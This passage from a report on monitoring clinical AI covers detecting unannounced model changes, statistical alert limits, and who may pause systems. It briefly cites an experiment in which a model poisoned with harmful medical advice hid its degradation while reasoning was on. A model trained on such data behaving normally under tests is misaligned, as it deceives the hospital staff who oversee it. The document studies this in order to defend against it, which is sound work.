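Language models' answers to clinical questions can change over time. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT on 12 treatment scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini's answers changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers followed the guidelines more closely and others less. The sample is small, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

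The style of an answer can change as much as its content. In Pu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3 used phrases such as "I can't" to limit its role in 10% of its answers, and GPT-5.4 did so in 42%. The newer model also had web search and extended reasoning turned on, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. A hospital could still use a shift this large as a warning sign, because software can count such phrases without anyone having to check whether the medical advice is correct.

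Published evidence on a model may also describe a different version from the one the hospital uses. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* gave different scores to releases that shared a name, such as Claude 3.5 from July and October 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticizes a review for treating several versions of GPT-4 as one treatment. A hospital that relies on a published study should check exactly which version was tested and when.

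### Version records and a reference test set

The easiest way to detect a change is to record which version is running. The HSCC recommends an inventory with each system's model version, the age of its training data and the versions of the software it depends on. The hospital should add the threshold or prompt, the cloud upgrade setting and the versions of connected scanners and laboratory equipment. If the product returns a version number with each answer, IT can log it automatically and alert the system owner when it changes.

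Some vendors don't disclose the exact model version. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* suggests that researchers in that case record the vendor's own label, the dates of use and any changes the vendor mentions, and save a set of typical outputs. A hospital can do the same and add the saved outputs to its reference test set.

For a system that always gives the same answer to the same case, such as the sepsis alert, a single new answer in the reference test set reveals a change. When a change affects a share p of all answers, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen cases reveals it is

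P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of answers affected | Chance with 200 cases | Chance with 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 26% |
| 1% | 87% | 95% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A small change in a small group is harder to find. Suppose a change affects one in ten answers for patients on chemotherapy and no answers for anyone else. A set with 20 such patients would reveal it 88% of the time, and a set with 60 would do so 99.8% of the time. The set should therefore include more patients from vulnerable groups than a random sample would. Comparing the sepsis alert's scores, as well as whether it fired, also helps because retraining will probably change nearly every score, even if few cross the threshold.

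Running the test set every week limits how long a change can go unnoticed. The sepsis alert fires about 75 times a week, so staff might respond to that many alerts from an altered system before the next test. Testing nightly would cut this to about 11, and takes little work if software can compare the system's scores.

Repeating the same 200 cases won't reveal a change that affects none of them. A simple remedy is to also rerun the system on 200 of last month's patients and compare the results with their original scores. IT has to save the data exactly as the system received them, because staff may have corrected the records since.

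The test cases should go through the same software that clinicians use. Pu and colleagues compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's direct connection for developers. With GPT-5.3, 98% of answers on the website invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% through the direct connection. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% and 99%. A hospital that tested only the direct connection could miss a change in what its staff see.

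### Models that answer differently each time

The table above doesn't apply to most generative systems, because their answers vary even when nothing has changed. Kaplan cites earlier research in which repeated runs of the same model version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one instance and 7.0% in another. At those rates, a test of 200 cases would produce about 6 or 14 different answers from an unchanged model. A hospital that investigated every different answer would have to investigate after almost every test.

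The first step is therefore to run the set several times in quick succession, while the system is presumably unchanged, and count the differences. Suppose 14 of 200 answers (7%) normally differ from the saved ones. The hospital could investigate when 22 or more differ. Chance alone would produce that result in about one test in 40, or roughly once a year with weekly tests.

This baseline makes small changes much harder to detect. If a change raises the share of differing answers from 7% to 12%, a single test has about a 70% chance of producing at least 22 differing answers. If the share rises only to 8%, the chance is about 8%. Using more cases improves these odds. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability rather than from the AI that judged its answers, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge. The extra cases should describe different patients,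 because rewordings of one case tend to produce related answers.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends fixing the model's settings, repeating each case and starting each one in a fresh session. When Pu and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 the same question repeatedly, two answers shared on average only about 65% of the clinical concepts they added. Hospitals should also ignore harmless differences in wording when comparing outputs. For a note-writing tool, it makes more sense to compare the medicines, doses, diagnoses and allergies in each note.

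Without a baseline, a hospital can easily mistake normal variation for a model change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by an Anthropic model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but a single failure could just as well be normal variation.

A test can also miss a real change. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training data were harmful. With reasoning turned off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Companies sometimes shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so the hospital should record this setting and ask the vendor to test the product with reasoning on and off.

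### Patterns in live output

A reference test set would not have detected the Scottish scanner upgrade. Its stored images would all have come from the old scanner software, so the AI would have kept giving the same answers on them. To find changes in incoming data, the hospital has to check data from current patients.

The number of alerts is a good first thing to monitor. If the sepsis alert averages 75 a week, normal variation will usually fall between about 50 and 100. A threefold rise, as in Scotland, would be obvious within two days. A 10% rise could take nearly three months to stand out, and longer if flu season also affected the count. IT should also track how often each laboratory result is missing, because this can reveal a broken data feed before the number of alerts changes.

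Comparing the AI's results with clinicians' helps rule out a change in the patients, which is a less likely explanation if only the AI's results change. But Kelly and colleagues saw large differences from week to week in both the AI's recall rate and the human readers', and concluded that drift is hard to detect in screening, where few women have cancer.

| Cause | Version record | Reference test set | Live output |
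|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Shows it if the vendor reports the version | Likely to show it | Shows large changes |
| Change behind a fixed model name | Doesn't show it | May show it | Shows large changes |
| New feature in existing software | Shows it if IT checks the release notes | Usually misses it | May show a new kind of output |
| Scanner or laboratory change | Shows it if the department reports it | Misses it | Likely to show it if the effect is large |

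The next section covers how far these figures can move before the hospital should pause the system.

### Component lists and late notice

For high- and critical-tier systems, the HSCC recommends that the contract require an "AI bill of materials", a list of what the product depends on. It should name the base model with its version and provider, the other software and outside services, the cloud host and its region, and the companies that process data for the vendor. It should also summarize where the training data came from and list known limitations. The vendor should send a new list with each material release.

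The list can be wrong even when the vendor has followed the contract, because a cloud company can upgrade the base model without the vendor releasing anything. A hospital can avoid much of this problem by also asking what the upgrade setting is, whether a router chooses the model, and who at the vendor receives the cloud company's notices. The list also helps when a problem with a model becomes public, because the hospital can quickly find every product that uses it.

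The HSCC's sample term allows notice "within 30 days of" a supplier's change, so a hospital could go uninformed for a month. If the sepsis vendor's supplier made a change on 1 June, the vendor could report it on 1 July. By then the alert would have fired about 320 times. If the change had lowered its sensitivity from 80% to 60%, it would have missed 40 patients with sepsis instead of 20. If the supplier had the same 30 days to tell the vendor, the delay could reach 60 days, and the alert would have fired about 640 times.

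Vendors don't always know about a supplier's change in advance, which may explain the wording. But the Health Sector Coordinating Council's third-party guide recommends advance notice, and a hospital can cite that recommendation in negotiations. The contract could require advance notice of any change the vendor plans or hears about in time, and notice of any other change within one working day of the vendor discovering it. The insulin agent needs a stricter term that requires the hospital's approval before anyone changes a component that affects doses.

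### Why vendors disclose so little

Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't reply. The other two, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Trade secrecy is one reason vendors can give for saying little. The HSCC accepts that a vendor may call its training data proprietary, in which case the hospital decides how much of a summary it needs. But a hospital can know that a model has changed without seeing its design or training data. A version number that changes from 41 to 42 would be enough to prompt a test, and would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

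Security is a better reason to withhold some details. The HSCC warns that a leaked system prompt, the standing instructions a vendor gives the model, can reveal the product's safeguards to attackers. The vendor can keep the prompt confidential and still report each edit's date and likely effect on clinical output.

If a vendor changes its product every week, hospitals would probably ignore emails about each change. The vendor would solve this problem by publishing a change log that the hospital's software can read and sending a separate warning whenever its own tests show a change in clinical answers.

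Finally, the vendor may not know what its suppliers have changed, which is a reason for it to check. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly test would cost 14 cents per model per year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The test works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace did. Elsewhere, the vendor can run its own reference test set.

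The contract is a more dependable protection against unannounced model changes than the federal transparency rules for decision-support tools in certified record systems. Those rules are aimed at describing a tool to its users, and even in full they wouldn't make a base-model company warn hospitals before each change. The health department has also proposed dropping some of them, as Palmieri and colleagues reported in 2026. The proposal has no effect until the department makes it final, so the hospital's compliance officer should check the current text before citing the rules to a vendor.

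### Whether the old approval still holds

If a weekly test shows that the sepsis alert has changed and the vendor can't say which version is running, nobody knows whether the evidence behind the approval still applies.

On a strict view, a system's approval lapses when its model changes unannounced. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* compares model updates to changes in a hospital's list of approved medicines and argues that updates "cannot be silent". *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for AI-generated dietary advice, accepts a partial retest only when a change is isolated and can't affect clinical decisions. Nobody can show that a change meets these conditions without knowing what changed, so the whole system would need retesting.

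But switching off the sepsis alert every time its version was uncertain could also harm patients, since it finds 80 cases a month. In the meantime, if none of 200 randomly chosen cases in the reference test set gives a different answer, the hospital can be 95% confident that the change affects fewer than 1.5% of answers. That could still be up to 25 of the 1,667 patients admitted each month, so an unchanged result justifies using the alert for a short time but doesn't renew its approval.

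The best compromise is to treat the approval as temporary from the day someone finds the problem. The system owner can add checks immediately. Within one working day, the chief medical officer decides whether to continue, restrict or pause a clinical system, and the chief information officer decides for the reminder texter. The table gives a starting point.

| Finding | Reminder texter | Sepsis alert | Insulin agent |
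|---|---|---|---|
| Version unknown, test answers unchanged | Continue | Continue for up to 14 days, with daily checks of the number of alerts | Remove its permission to write orders; a nurse or physician confirms each suggested dose |
| Version unknown, some answers changed | Continue while staff read a sample of messages | Restore the old version if possible; otherwise use the alert only on wards that complete at least 90% of their own sepsis checks | Pause |
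| Answers clearly unsafe, or no test possible | Pause | Pause | Pause |

The insulin agent gets the strictest treatment because a wrong dose can harm a patient within hours. Nurse confirmation of each dose is acceptable only while the test answers stay the same, because nurses may stop checking doses carefully.

If the vendor identifies the version within 14 days, the hospital can review it like any announced update. If the vendor doesn't, the chief medical officer should end the temporary approval and return the alert to a silent run. Some vendors may never be able to identify a version. The hospital can still approve their products for uses in which a clinician checks every output, such as drafting notes, but it shouldn't let them change doses. The approval should state that it depends on regular tests.

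The hospital also has to look back at patients whom the change may already have affected. If the test set can detect the change, it probably happened after the last normal test. With weekly tests, staff would have about 75 sepsis alerts to review, along with the records of patients who had no alert. If the hospital saved the data for the patients without alerts and the old version is still available, it can run the data through that version to find those who should have had one.

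## Choosing the measurements that trigger a pause

Each AI system needs limits so that staff know when a change in its measurements calls for action. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which specify what to measure, when to review it, who has to act on a change and what that person should do.

Other hospitals have been less systematic. Most institutions interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described ad hoc methods. One informatics chief recalled settling for a yearly check because nobody had been checking anything. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a manufacturer's plan for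 surveillance after launch.

### Fast and slow signals

Fast signals show within hours or days that something has changed, while slow signals take weeks or months to show whether the system is still accurate and whether patients are doing well.

| Signal for the sepsis alert | When the hospital knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Within hours | Doesn't show whether the gap matters |
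| Number of alerts | The same day | Can look normal while the alert fires for the wrong patients |
| Override rate (share of alerts staff dismiss) | Within days | Staff may dismiss correct alerts or accept wrong ones |
| Staff reports | Within days, if at all | Most staff report nothing |
| Accuracy against confirmed diagnoses | After weeks | Treatment can change the result |
| Patient outcomes | After months | Many other things affect them |

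A fast signal can be real but harmless. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitors the inputs to a model that ranks chronically ill patients for nursing follow-up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that this monitoring detected a shift in one blood test in mid-2023. A signal like this is worth investigating but doesn't justify a pause, because the shift could have distorted the model's scores only if the test had carried more weight in them.

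Override rates are ambiguous too. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions over three months in which readers at two NHS trusts accepted or rejected the output of chest X-ray AI. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The AI hadn't changed, so the rise suggests readers were checking it less carefully. A hospital should therefore investigate a falling override rate as well as a rising one.

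Technical measurements can miss problems if software corrects errors before anyone counts them. When Shah and colleagues tested Canvas Medical's note-writing agent, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note had an error, but automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%. A dashboard that counted only completed notes would still look normal if the number of errors doubled.

Patients and families often notice harm early, but Joyce and colleagues point out that hospital AI is largely invisible to them. A patient can complain about late antibiotics but is unlikely to know that an alert failed to fire. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that complaints and serious incidents alone are unlikely to be enough to monitor generative AI.

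Patient outcomes matter most, but they are poor triggers for a pause. At a 10% death rate, the hypothetical hospital would usually have 4 to 16 sepsis deaths a month, so a small rise in the rate could go unnoticed for years.

### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

The sepsis alert can appear less accurate when it leads to successful early treatment. It correctly flags 80 patients a month. Suppose prompt antibiotics stop the illness in 20 of them before it meets the hospital's definition of sepsis. Chart reviewers will then confirm only 60 cases among the 320 alerts, so the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 25% to 19%. The 20 cases the alert missed still count, so its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%.

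The error can also go in the opposite direction when an alert prompts the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. This may have happened in the four-system study of Epic's model.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain that monitoring a model without accounting for the effect of treatment on patients' outcomes can cause extra false alarms. Leaving out treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining patients are mostly those the model scored as low risk. The researchers also used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse.

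Vanderbilt University Medical Center faced a similar ambiguity with a model that predicts readmissions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) reports that the model's predictions stayed accurate from January 2018 to March 2022, but that actual readmissions may have started to fall below the predicted number in the last year. Either the model had begun to overestimate the risk or the hospital had become better at keeping patients well.

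No simple correction removes the problem. For the sepsis alert, reviewers can judge each flagged patient on what the chart showed when the alert fired, without seeing the later treatment. The hospital can also check whether treatment changed when measured accuracy did. If nurses have just started giving antibiotics sooner, a small fall in measured accuracy is weak grounds for a pause.

### A limit for the number of alerts

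A control limit marks a value that normal variation rarely reaches. The sepsis alert fires 10.5 times a day on average. If alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k alerts is

P(k) = e^(−10.5) × 10.5^k / k!

The chance of 21 or more alerts is 0.28%, so a limit of "more than 20 alerts" would cause a false alarm about once a year. The hospital also needs a lower limit, since a broken data feed can stop the alerts. Two or fewer alerts would occur by chance about once every 18 months.

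One false alarm a year is manageable for a hospital with one AI system, but the same error rate would be a problem for CommonSpirit Health, which has 260 tools. With one daily check per tool, staff would get 0.0028 × 260 = 0.7 false alarms a day, or about 265 a year. At an hour each, that is more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. With five checks per tool, there would be three or four false alarms a day, and staff would probably start ignoring the alarms.

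Raising the limit to "more than 23 alerts" cuts false alarms to one every 16 days across all 260 systems, but real problems take longer to detect. If a fault doubled the sepsis alert's volume to 21 a day, alerts would exceed the original limit on 53% of days and the higher one on 28%. The average time to detect the fault would rise from about two days to three and a half.

These figures hold only if chance alone makes one day differ from another. Flu seasons and quiet weekends add more variation. If the variance were twice the Poisson variance, the count would exceed 20 on about 2.8% of days under a common model of such variation, producing ten times as many false alarms. Before using its limits, the hospital should therefore test them on counts from the silent run.

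### A limit for accuracy

The hospital has about 23 sepsis cases a week, and the alert should catch 80% of them, or about 18. The chance that it catches 13 or fewer although nothing is wrong is

P = Σ C(23, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(23−k), for k from 0 to 13

where C(23, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 23. The result is 0.9%. The table compares this limit with its neighbours.

| Limit on cases caught in a week | False alarms at 80% sensitivity | Chance per week of detecting a fall to 70% | Chance per week of detecting a fall to 60% |
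|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 0.25% of weeks (one in eight years) | 5% | 29% |
| 13 or fewer | 0.9% of weeks (one in two years) | 12% | 44% |
| 14 or fewer | 2.7% of weeks (three in two years) | 23% | 61% |

Even a serious fall to 60% would go undetected under the middle limit in more than half of all weeks. Detection would take an average of 2.25 weeks, plus the time needed to confirm diagnoses. If patients' stays and the chart review together take three weeks, the hospital would learn of the fall after about five weeks.

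*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a view that monitoring should minimise exposure to a faulty model, not only estimate its performance. On this view, the hospital should count the patients affected by each delay. At 60% sensitivity, the alert misses 4.6 more patients a week than it should, or about 24 in five weeks. Loosening the limit to 14 would prevent about three of these misses. Cutting the three-week delay to one week would prevent about nine, so paying clinicians to review charts sooner helps more than adjusting the limit.

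### Cumulative-sum charts

A weekly limit doesn't count misses from earlier weeks. Suppose the alert misses 8, 7 and 8 patients in three successive weeks. No week reaches the limit of ten misses, but the average is well above the expected 4.6 a week.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up such small excesses. Each week, the analyst subtracts 6 from the number of missed cases and adds the result to a running total, which can't go below zero. The chart signals when the total reaches 5. In a normal week, the subtraction brings the total back towards zero. In the example, the total goes from 2 to 3 to 5, so the chart signals in the third week.

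This chart gives a false alarm about once every 108 weeks, close to the weekly limit's rate of once every 112. It detects a fall to 70% after an average of five weeks instead of eight. For a fall to 60%, it is only about a day faster, because a large fall soon triggers either method. CUSUM charts are therefore most useful for detecting gradual decline.

Luis and colleagues used more elaborate CUSUM charts, which adjust for patients' age and sex, on two companies' chest X-ray products. Each chart looked for either a doubling or a halving in the odds that the AI would report a particular finding, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. That rate is sensible for one chart, but a product that reports ten findings needs 20 charts, two for each finding. If the charts were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

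The AI's output was stable for most findings. The study was a simulation on stored images, and its team included staff of Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform. The team lost one trust's raw data because it extracted the records after the platform's 30-day retention period, so it could report on the inputs and the AI's output at only one site. A hospital that needs five weeks to discover a fall in accuracy has to keep its data for much longer than 30 days.

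### Look, restrict or pause

A limit should state what happens when the system crosses it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends responses that depend on the risk, from review and recalibration to restriction and withdrawal. Three levels are enough for most purposes. At the lowest level, the system owner investigates the measurement while the system keeps running. The next level restricts what the system may do or where it runs. The highest is an automatic pause, which switches the system off without waiting for a person to decide.

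The limits below are invented starting points.

| System and tier | Look | Restrict | Pause automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder texter, medium | Twice the usual number of failed messages | Complaints from one clinic: stop that clinic's messages | More than three times the usual number of messages in an hour |
| Sepsis alert, high | More than 20 alerts in a day, two or fewer, or a CUSUM signal | Two different signals in one week: use it only on wards that complete their own sepsis checks | Failed data feed, with an immediate notice to every ward |
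| Insulin agent, critical | Nurses change more doses than usual | Any unexplained shift in doses: remove permission to write orders | A dose above the written maximum, an out-of-date blood-sugar reading, or a severe low after a dose |

Automatic pauses suit the texter because pausing it by mistake causes only a few missed appointments. They also suit the insulin agent because, although a mistaken pause gives nurses extra work, leaving the agent on by mistake could kill someone within hours.

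The sepsis alert is a harder case because patients can be harmed either by pausing it when it works or by leaving it on when it doesn't. A day with 21 alerts might mean a faulty laboratory feed, or it might be the worst day of flu season, when an automatic pause could remove the alert while the most patients have sepsis. A person should check the cause before switching the alert off. A feed that stops entirely is different, because the alert has already stopped working and the main danger is that nurses take the absence of alerts as reassurance.

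A hospital can reduce false alarms by requiring two different signals before it restricts an AI system, provided the signals don't share a cause. A single laboratory fault may change both alert volume and the amount of missing data, whereas alert volume and a rise in staff reports are more independent.

### When one event is enough

Some events justify a pause without any calculation. If the insulin agent orders ten times the correct dose, nobody should wait to see whether it happens again. Statistics would also support the pause, because an error that should happen at most once in ten years has a less than 1% chance of appearing in the first month.

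The hospital should list these events before launch. The insulin agent's list could include a dose above the written maximum and a dose for the wrong patient. The sepsis alert's list should include any display of one patient's results under another patient's name, since that reveals a fault that nobody accepted. One missed case of sepsis doesn't belong on the list, because the hospital approved the alert knowing that it would miss about 20 a month.

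A single event also needs a different kind of investigation. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) argues that overall performance figures rarely explain why a particular failure happened. It proposes a blameless case review, modelled on the conferences where surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Staff preserve the AI's input and output, its version, the user's role and any logs. Reviewers then identify what exposed the weakness, how it created a risk, how it affected care and what has to change. Two clinicians classified five example cases and agreed on every point. Five cases are too few to show that the method works in a busy hospital, but saving the evidence on the first day is worthwhile whichever method a hospital uses.

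### What monitoring has found at Vanderbilt, UCSF and Stanford

Vanderbilt uses a model to predict suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. The model appeared to get much worse from February 2021, when the number jumped to 136. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* attributes the jump to a decision to run the model on a much broader group of patients. Within the original group, the number stayed close to its first-year level, at 22. Switching the model off everywhere would have been a mistake. The obvious restriction was to return to the original group while the hospital decided whether 136 screenings per case were worthwhile.

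Vanderbilt has since built a monitoring dashboard called VAMOS. According to Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025), clinicians, leaders and technical experts shaped the prototypes in nine design sessions. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that hospitals can set safety bounds for accuracy, fairness, drift and staff responses, and that pausing a model is one possible reaction. It gives no examples of problems the dashboard has caught. The Digital Medicine Society says Vanderbilt's greatest challenge is making sure someone acts on what the dashboard shows.

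Healthcare Innovation's *UCSF to Develop AI Monitoring Platform for Clinical Care* reports that the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) received a $5 million gift for its monitoring platform, IMPACC. Most hospitals could not spend that much, but they could copy how UCSF chose its measures for note-writing tools. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains that a panel rated each candidate measure from 1 to 9, and a measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. These cutoffs keep the list manageable but can exclude an important measure because its data are hard to get.

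UCSF's experience also shows how little staff reports may reveal. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that physicians sent in a note-writing app between June 2024 and October 2025. In that period, 470 physicians used the app for 50,123 patient visits. Only 55 of them sent written comments, and one physician sent 151 of the 467. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned medication errors, such as wrong doses. A cluster of comments about sleep medicine seems to have come largely from one specialist.

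The 415 physicians who sent no comments may have seen no errors, or they may have corrected them without telling anyone. A hospital therefore can't treat the number of comments as an error rate, but it can still investigate after a single comment about a wrong dose.

Stanford has published the most detailed figures, for ChatEHR, a tool that lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations over 12 weeks. On average, each summary contained 0.73 statements that the record didn't support and 1.60 that contradicted it. If the sample was typical, clinicians received about 17,000 such statements in those weeks. Many were probably harmless, since the count includes errors of any severity.

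A hospital that monitored only clinicians' ratings would have missed much of the problem with unsupported statements. About 5% of users gave feedback, and 73% of the ratings for patient-history summaries were positive, but half of all the summaries checked had at least two unsupported statements.

Stanford also built seven automated tools that perform fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. When clinicians gave feedback on the hospice tool's suggestions, they agreed with 81% of them, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice. Tracking both figures shows whether the weak point is the AI or what happens afterwards. Another tool, which screens patients for transfer to another unit, has no accuracy figure because Stanford launched it before consistently collecting feedback.

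Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a method, developed by Stanford researchers, that estimates the uncertainty in an imaging AI's reading of a possible brain bleed. The estimate can warn clinicians at the point of care instead of after an audit.

### Rare errors in generated text

The sepsis alert can fail in two ways, by firing wrongly or by failing to fire when it should, but a generated note can be wrong in many more ways, and its next serious error may not resemble the last. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, gave an example in slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. A physician and patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the software wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

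Random checks are unlikely to find rare but dangerous errors. If one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous medication error, a clinician who reads 50 notes a week has a 5% chance of seeing one in any given week. To have a 95% chance, the clinician would need to read about 3,000 notes, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

Software can narrow the search by comparing the medicines and doses in each note with the orders in the record. It might have caught the tacrolimus error if the physician had already entered the order to stop. It cannot catch errors that nothing else in the record would reveal, such as the omission of a symptom the patient mentioned.

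Another option is to combine error counts from several tools. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests monitoring tools together if they share a model and an ability, such as summarising. Suppose three tools normally produce one serious omission a month each, and one month each produces three. A single tool would produce three or more by chance in about 8% of months, but the three tools together would produce nine or more in only 0.4%. The paper's own example is also hypothetical, so the method still needs testing in practice.

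Different products can share weaknesses too. Confusion over who said what accounted for 9.5% of the safety-related comments at UCSF and appeared in 7.5% of the comments that Shah and colleagues collected on Canvas's agent. A hospital that finds this error in one tool should check its other tools for it.

A second language model, or AI judge, can read every note and flag suspicious ones for a clinician, but the judge can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, and having clinicians review new cases as well. They should read some notes the judge accepted as well as some it rejected. Otherwise, the hospital could miss errors that the judge can't recognise.

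Error rates alone are a weak trigger for pausing a note-writing tool, so the hospital can instead set limits by the kind of error. One wrong dose in a signed note should prompt a search for similar errors the same day. If the search finds a second error with the same cause, the tool should stop drafting medication lists and treatment plans until the vendor has fixed the cause. A note filed in the wrong patient's chart should pause the tool at once.

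## Giving named people the power to stop a system at once

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that Epic's sepsis model was sending more alerts than they could handle. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Its clinical AI committee, chaired by Karandeep Singh, switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter Singh co-wrote, says the model raised spurious alerts because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis in the hospital's patients.

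Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021).

| Week, counted from each system's first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
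| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Two weeks in, the number of alerts was only 9% higher than before the pandemic, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients. But the share of patients with an alert had already risen by more than half, so a hospital that watched only the number of alerts would have noticed the increase late.

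Michigan paused the model without proof that it was faulty. The 24-hospital study didn't measure accuracy, and the patients who remained were sicker on average, so even a sound model would have flagged more of them. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says the nurses' reports ultimately led to the pause. That seems a good enough reason, since an alert that nobody has time to answer does little for patients, however accurate it is.

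The pause stopped the alerts but apparently not the model. Researchers later analysed scores for hospital stays up to December 2020, so the software seems to have kept scoring patients in the background. Finlayson's letter describes the committee's decision as decommissioning the model, while the later count describes it as a pause. The alerts must have resumed at some point, because Michigan was using the same version for live alerts when it moved to version 2. Neither paper reports what happened to patients with sepsis while the alerts were off.

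Pausing an AI alert may do little harm when it mostly repeats what clinicians already suspect. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adult hospital patients. Based on scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance, for scores produced before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

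Hospitals publish few accounts like Michigan's, but a recent pause elsewhere shows how little warning they may get. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July. Any clinical product built on one of those models would have needed a substitute or fallback from the first day and for almost three weeks, through no fault of the hospital or the vendor.

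### What waiting for a meeting costs

When meetings are monthly, as they are at Michigan Medicine and as the HSCC recommends, a fault found on a random day waits 15 days on average for the next one. In that time, the invented hospital's sepsis alert fires about 160 times. If the fault has cut the alert's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, it misses 20 patients with sepsis instead of 10. An insulin agent that sets four doses a day for 20 patients would set 1,200 doses in the same 15 days.

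Michigan's committee can call an extra meeting, as it may have done in 2020, but its charter gives nobody the power to pause a system before the members have met. Under the policy that Nebraska Medicine shares with the University of Nebraska Medical Center, staff must report unsafe output promptly and may not conceal it. A committee review and a separate final decision follow, which may suit a problem that develops slowly but would be too late to prevent a dosing error the same night.

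Other industries have the same gap. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing depended on the type of harm. In cases of informational or economic harm, someone usually had the means to intervene but nobody had clear authority. In cases involving physical harm or agents, the technical means were usually missing. The database isn't a sample of hospitals, so the 80% is weak evidence about them, but the split is still a useful guide to what could go wrong. The sepsis alert is easy to hide, but there may be nobody authorised to hide it. The insulin agent may have a responsible physician but no working switch.

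### Ignoring an output, suspending a ward, shutting a system down

Staff can respond to a bad output at three levels, and a hospital should give each to different people.

| Action | Who may take it | Effect | Next duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one output | Any clinician treating the patient | Changes that patient's care only | Report the output if it was dangerous |
| Suspend use on a ward | The nurse in charge of the ward | The ward uses its fallback procedure; other wards carry on | Tell the holder of the stop power within an hour |
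| Shut the system down everywhere | The holder of the stop power, or a deputy | Every ward uses its fallback procedure | Tell every ward at once, then the accountable executive |

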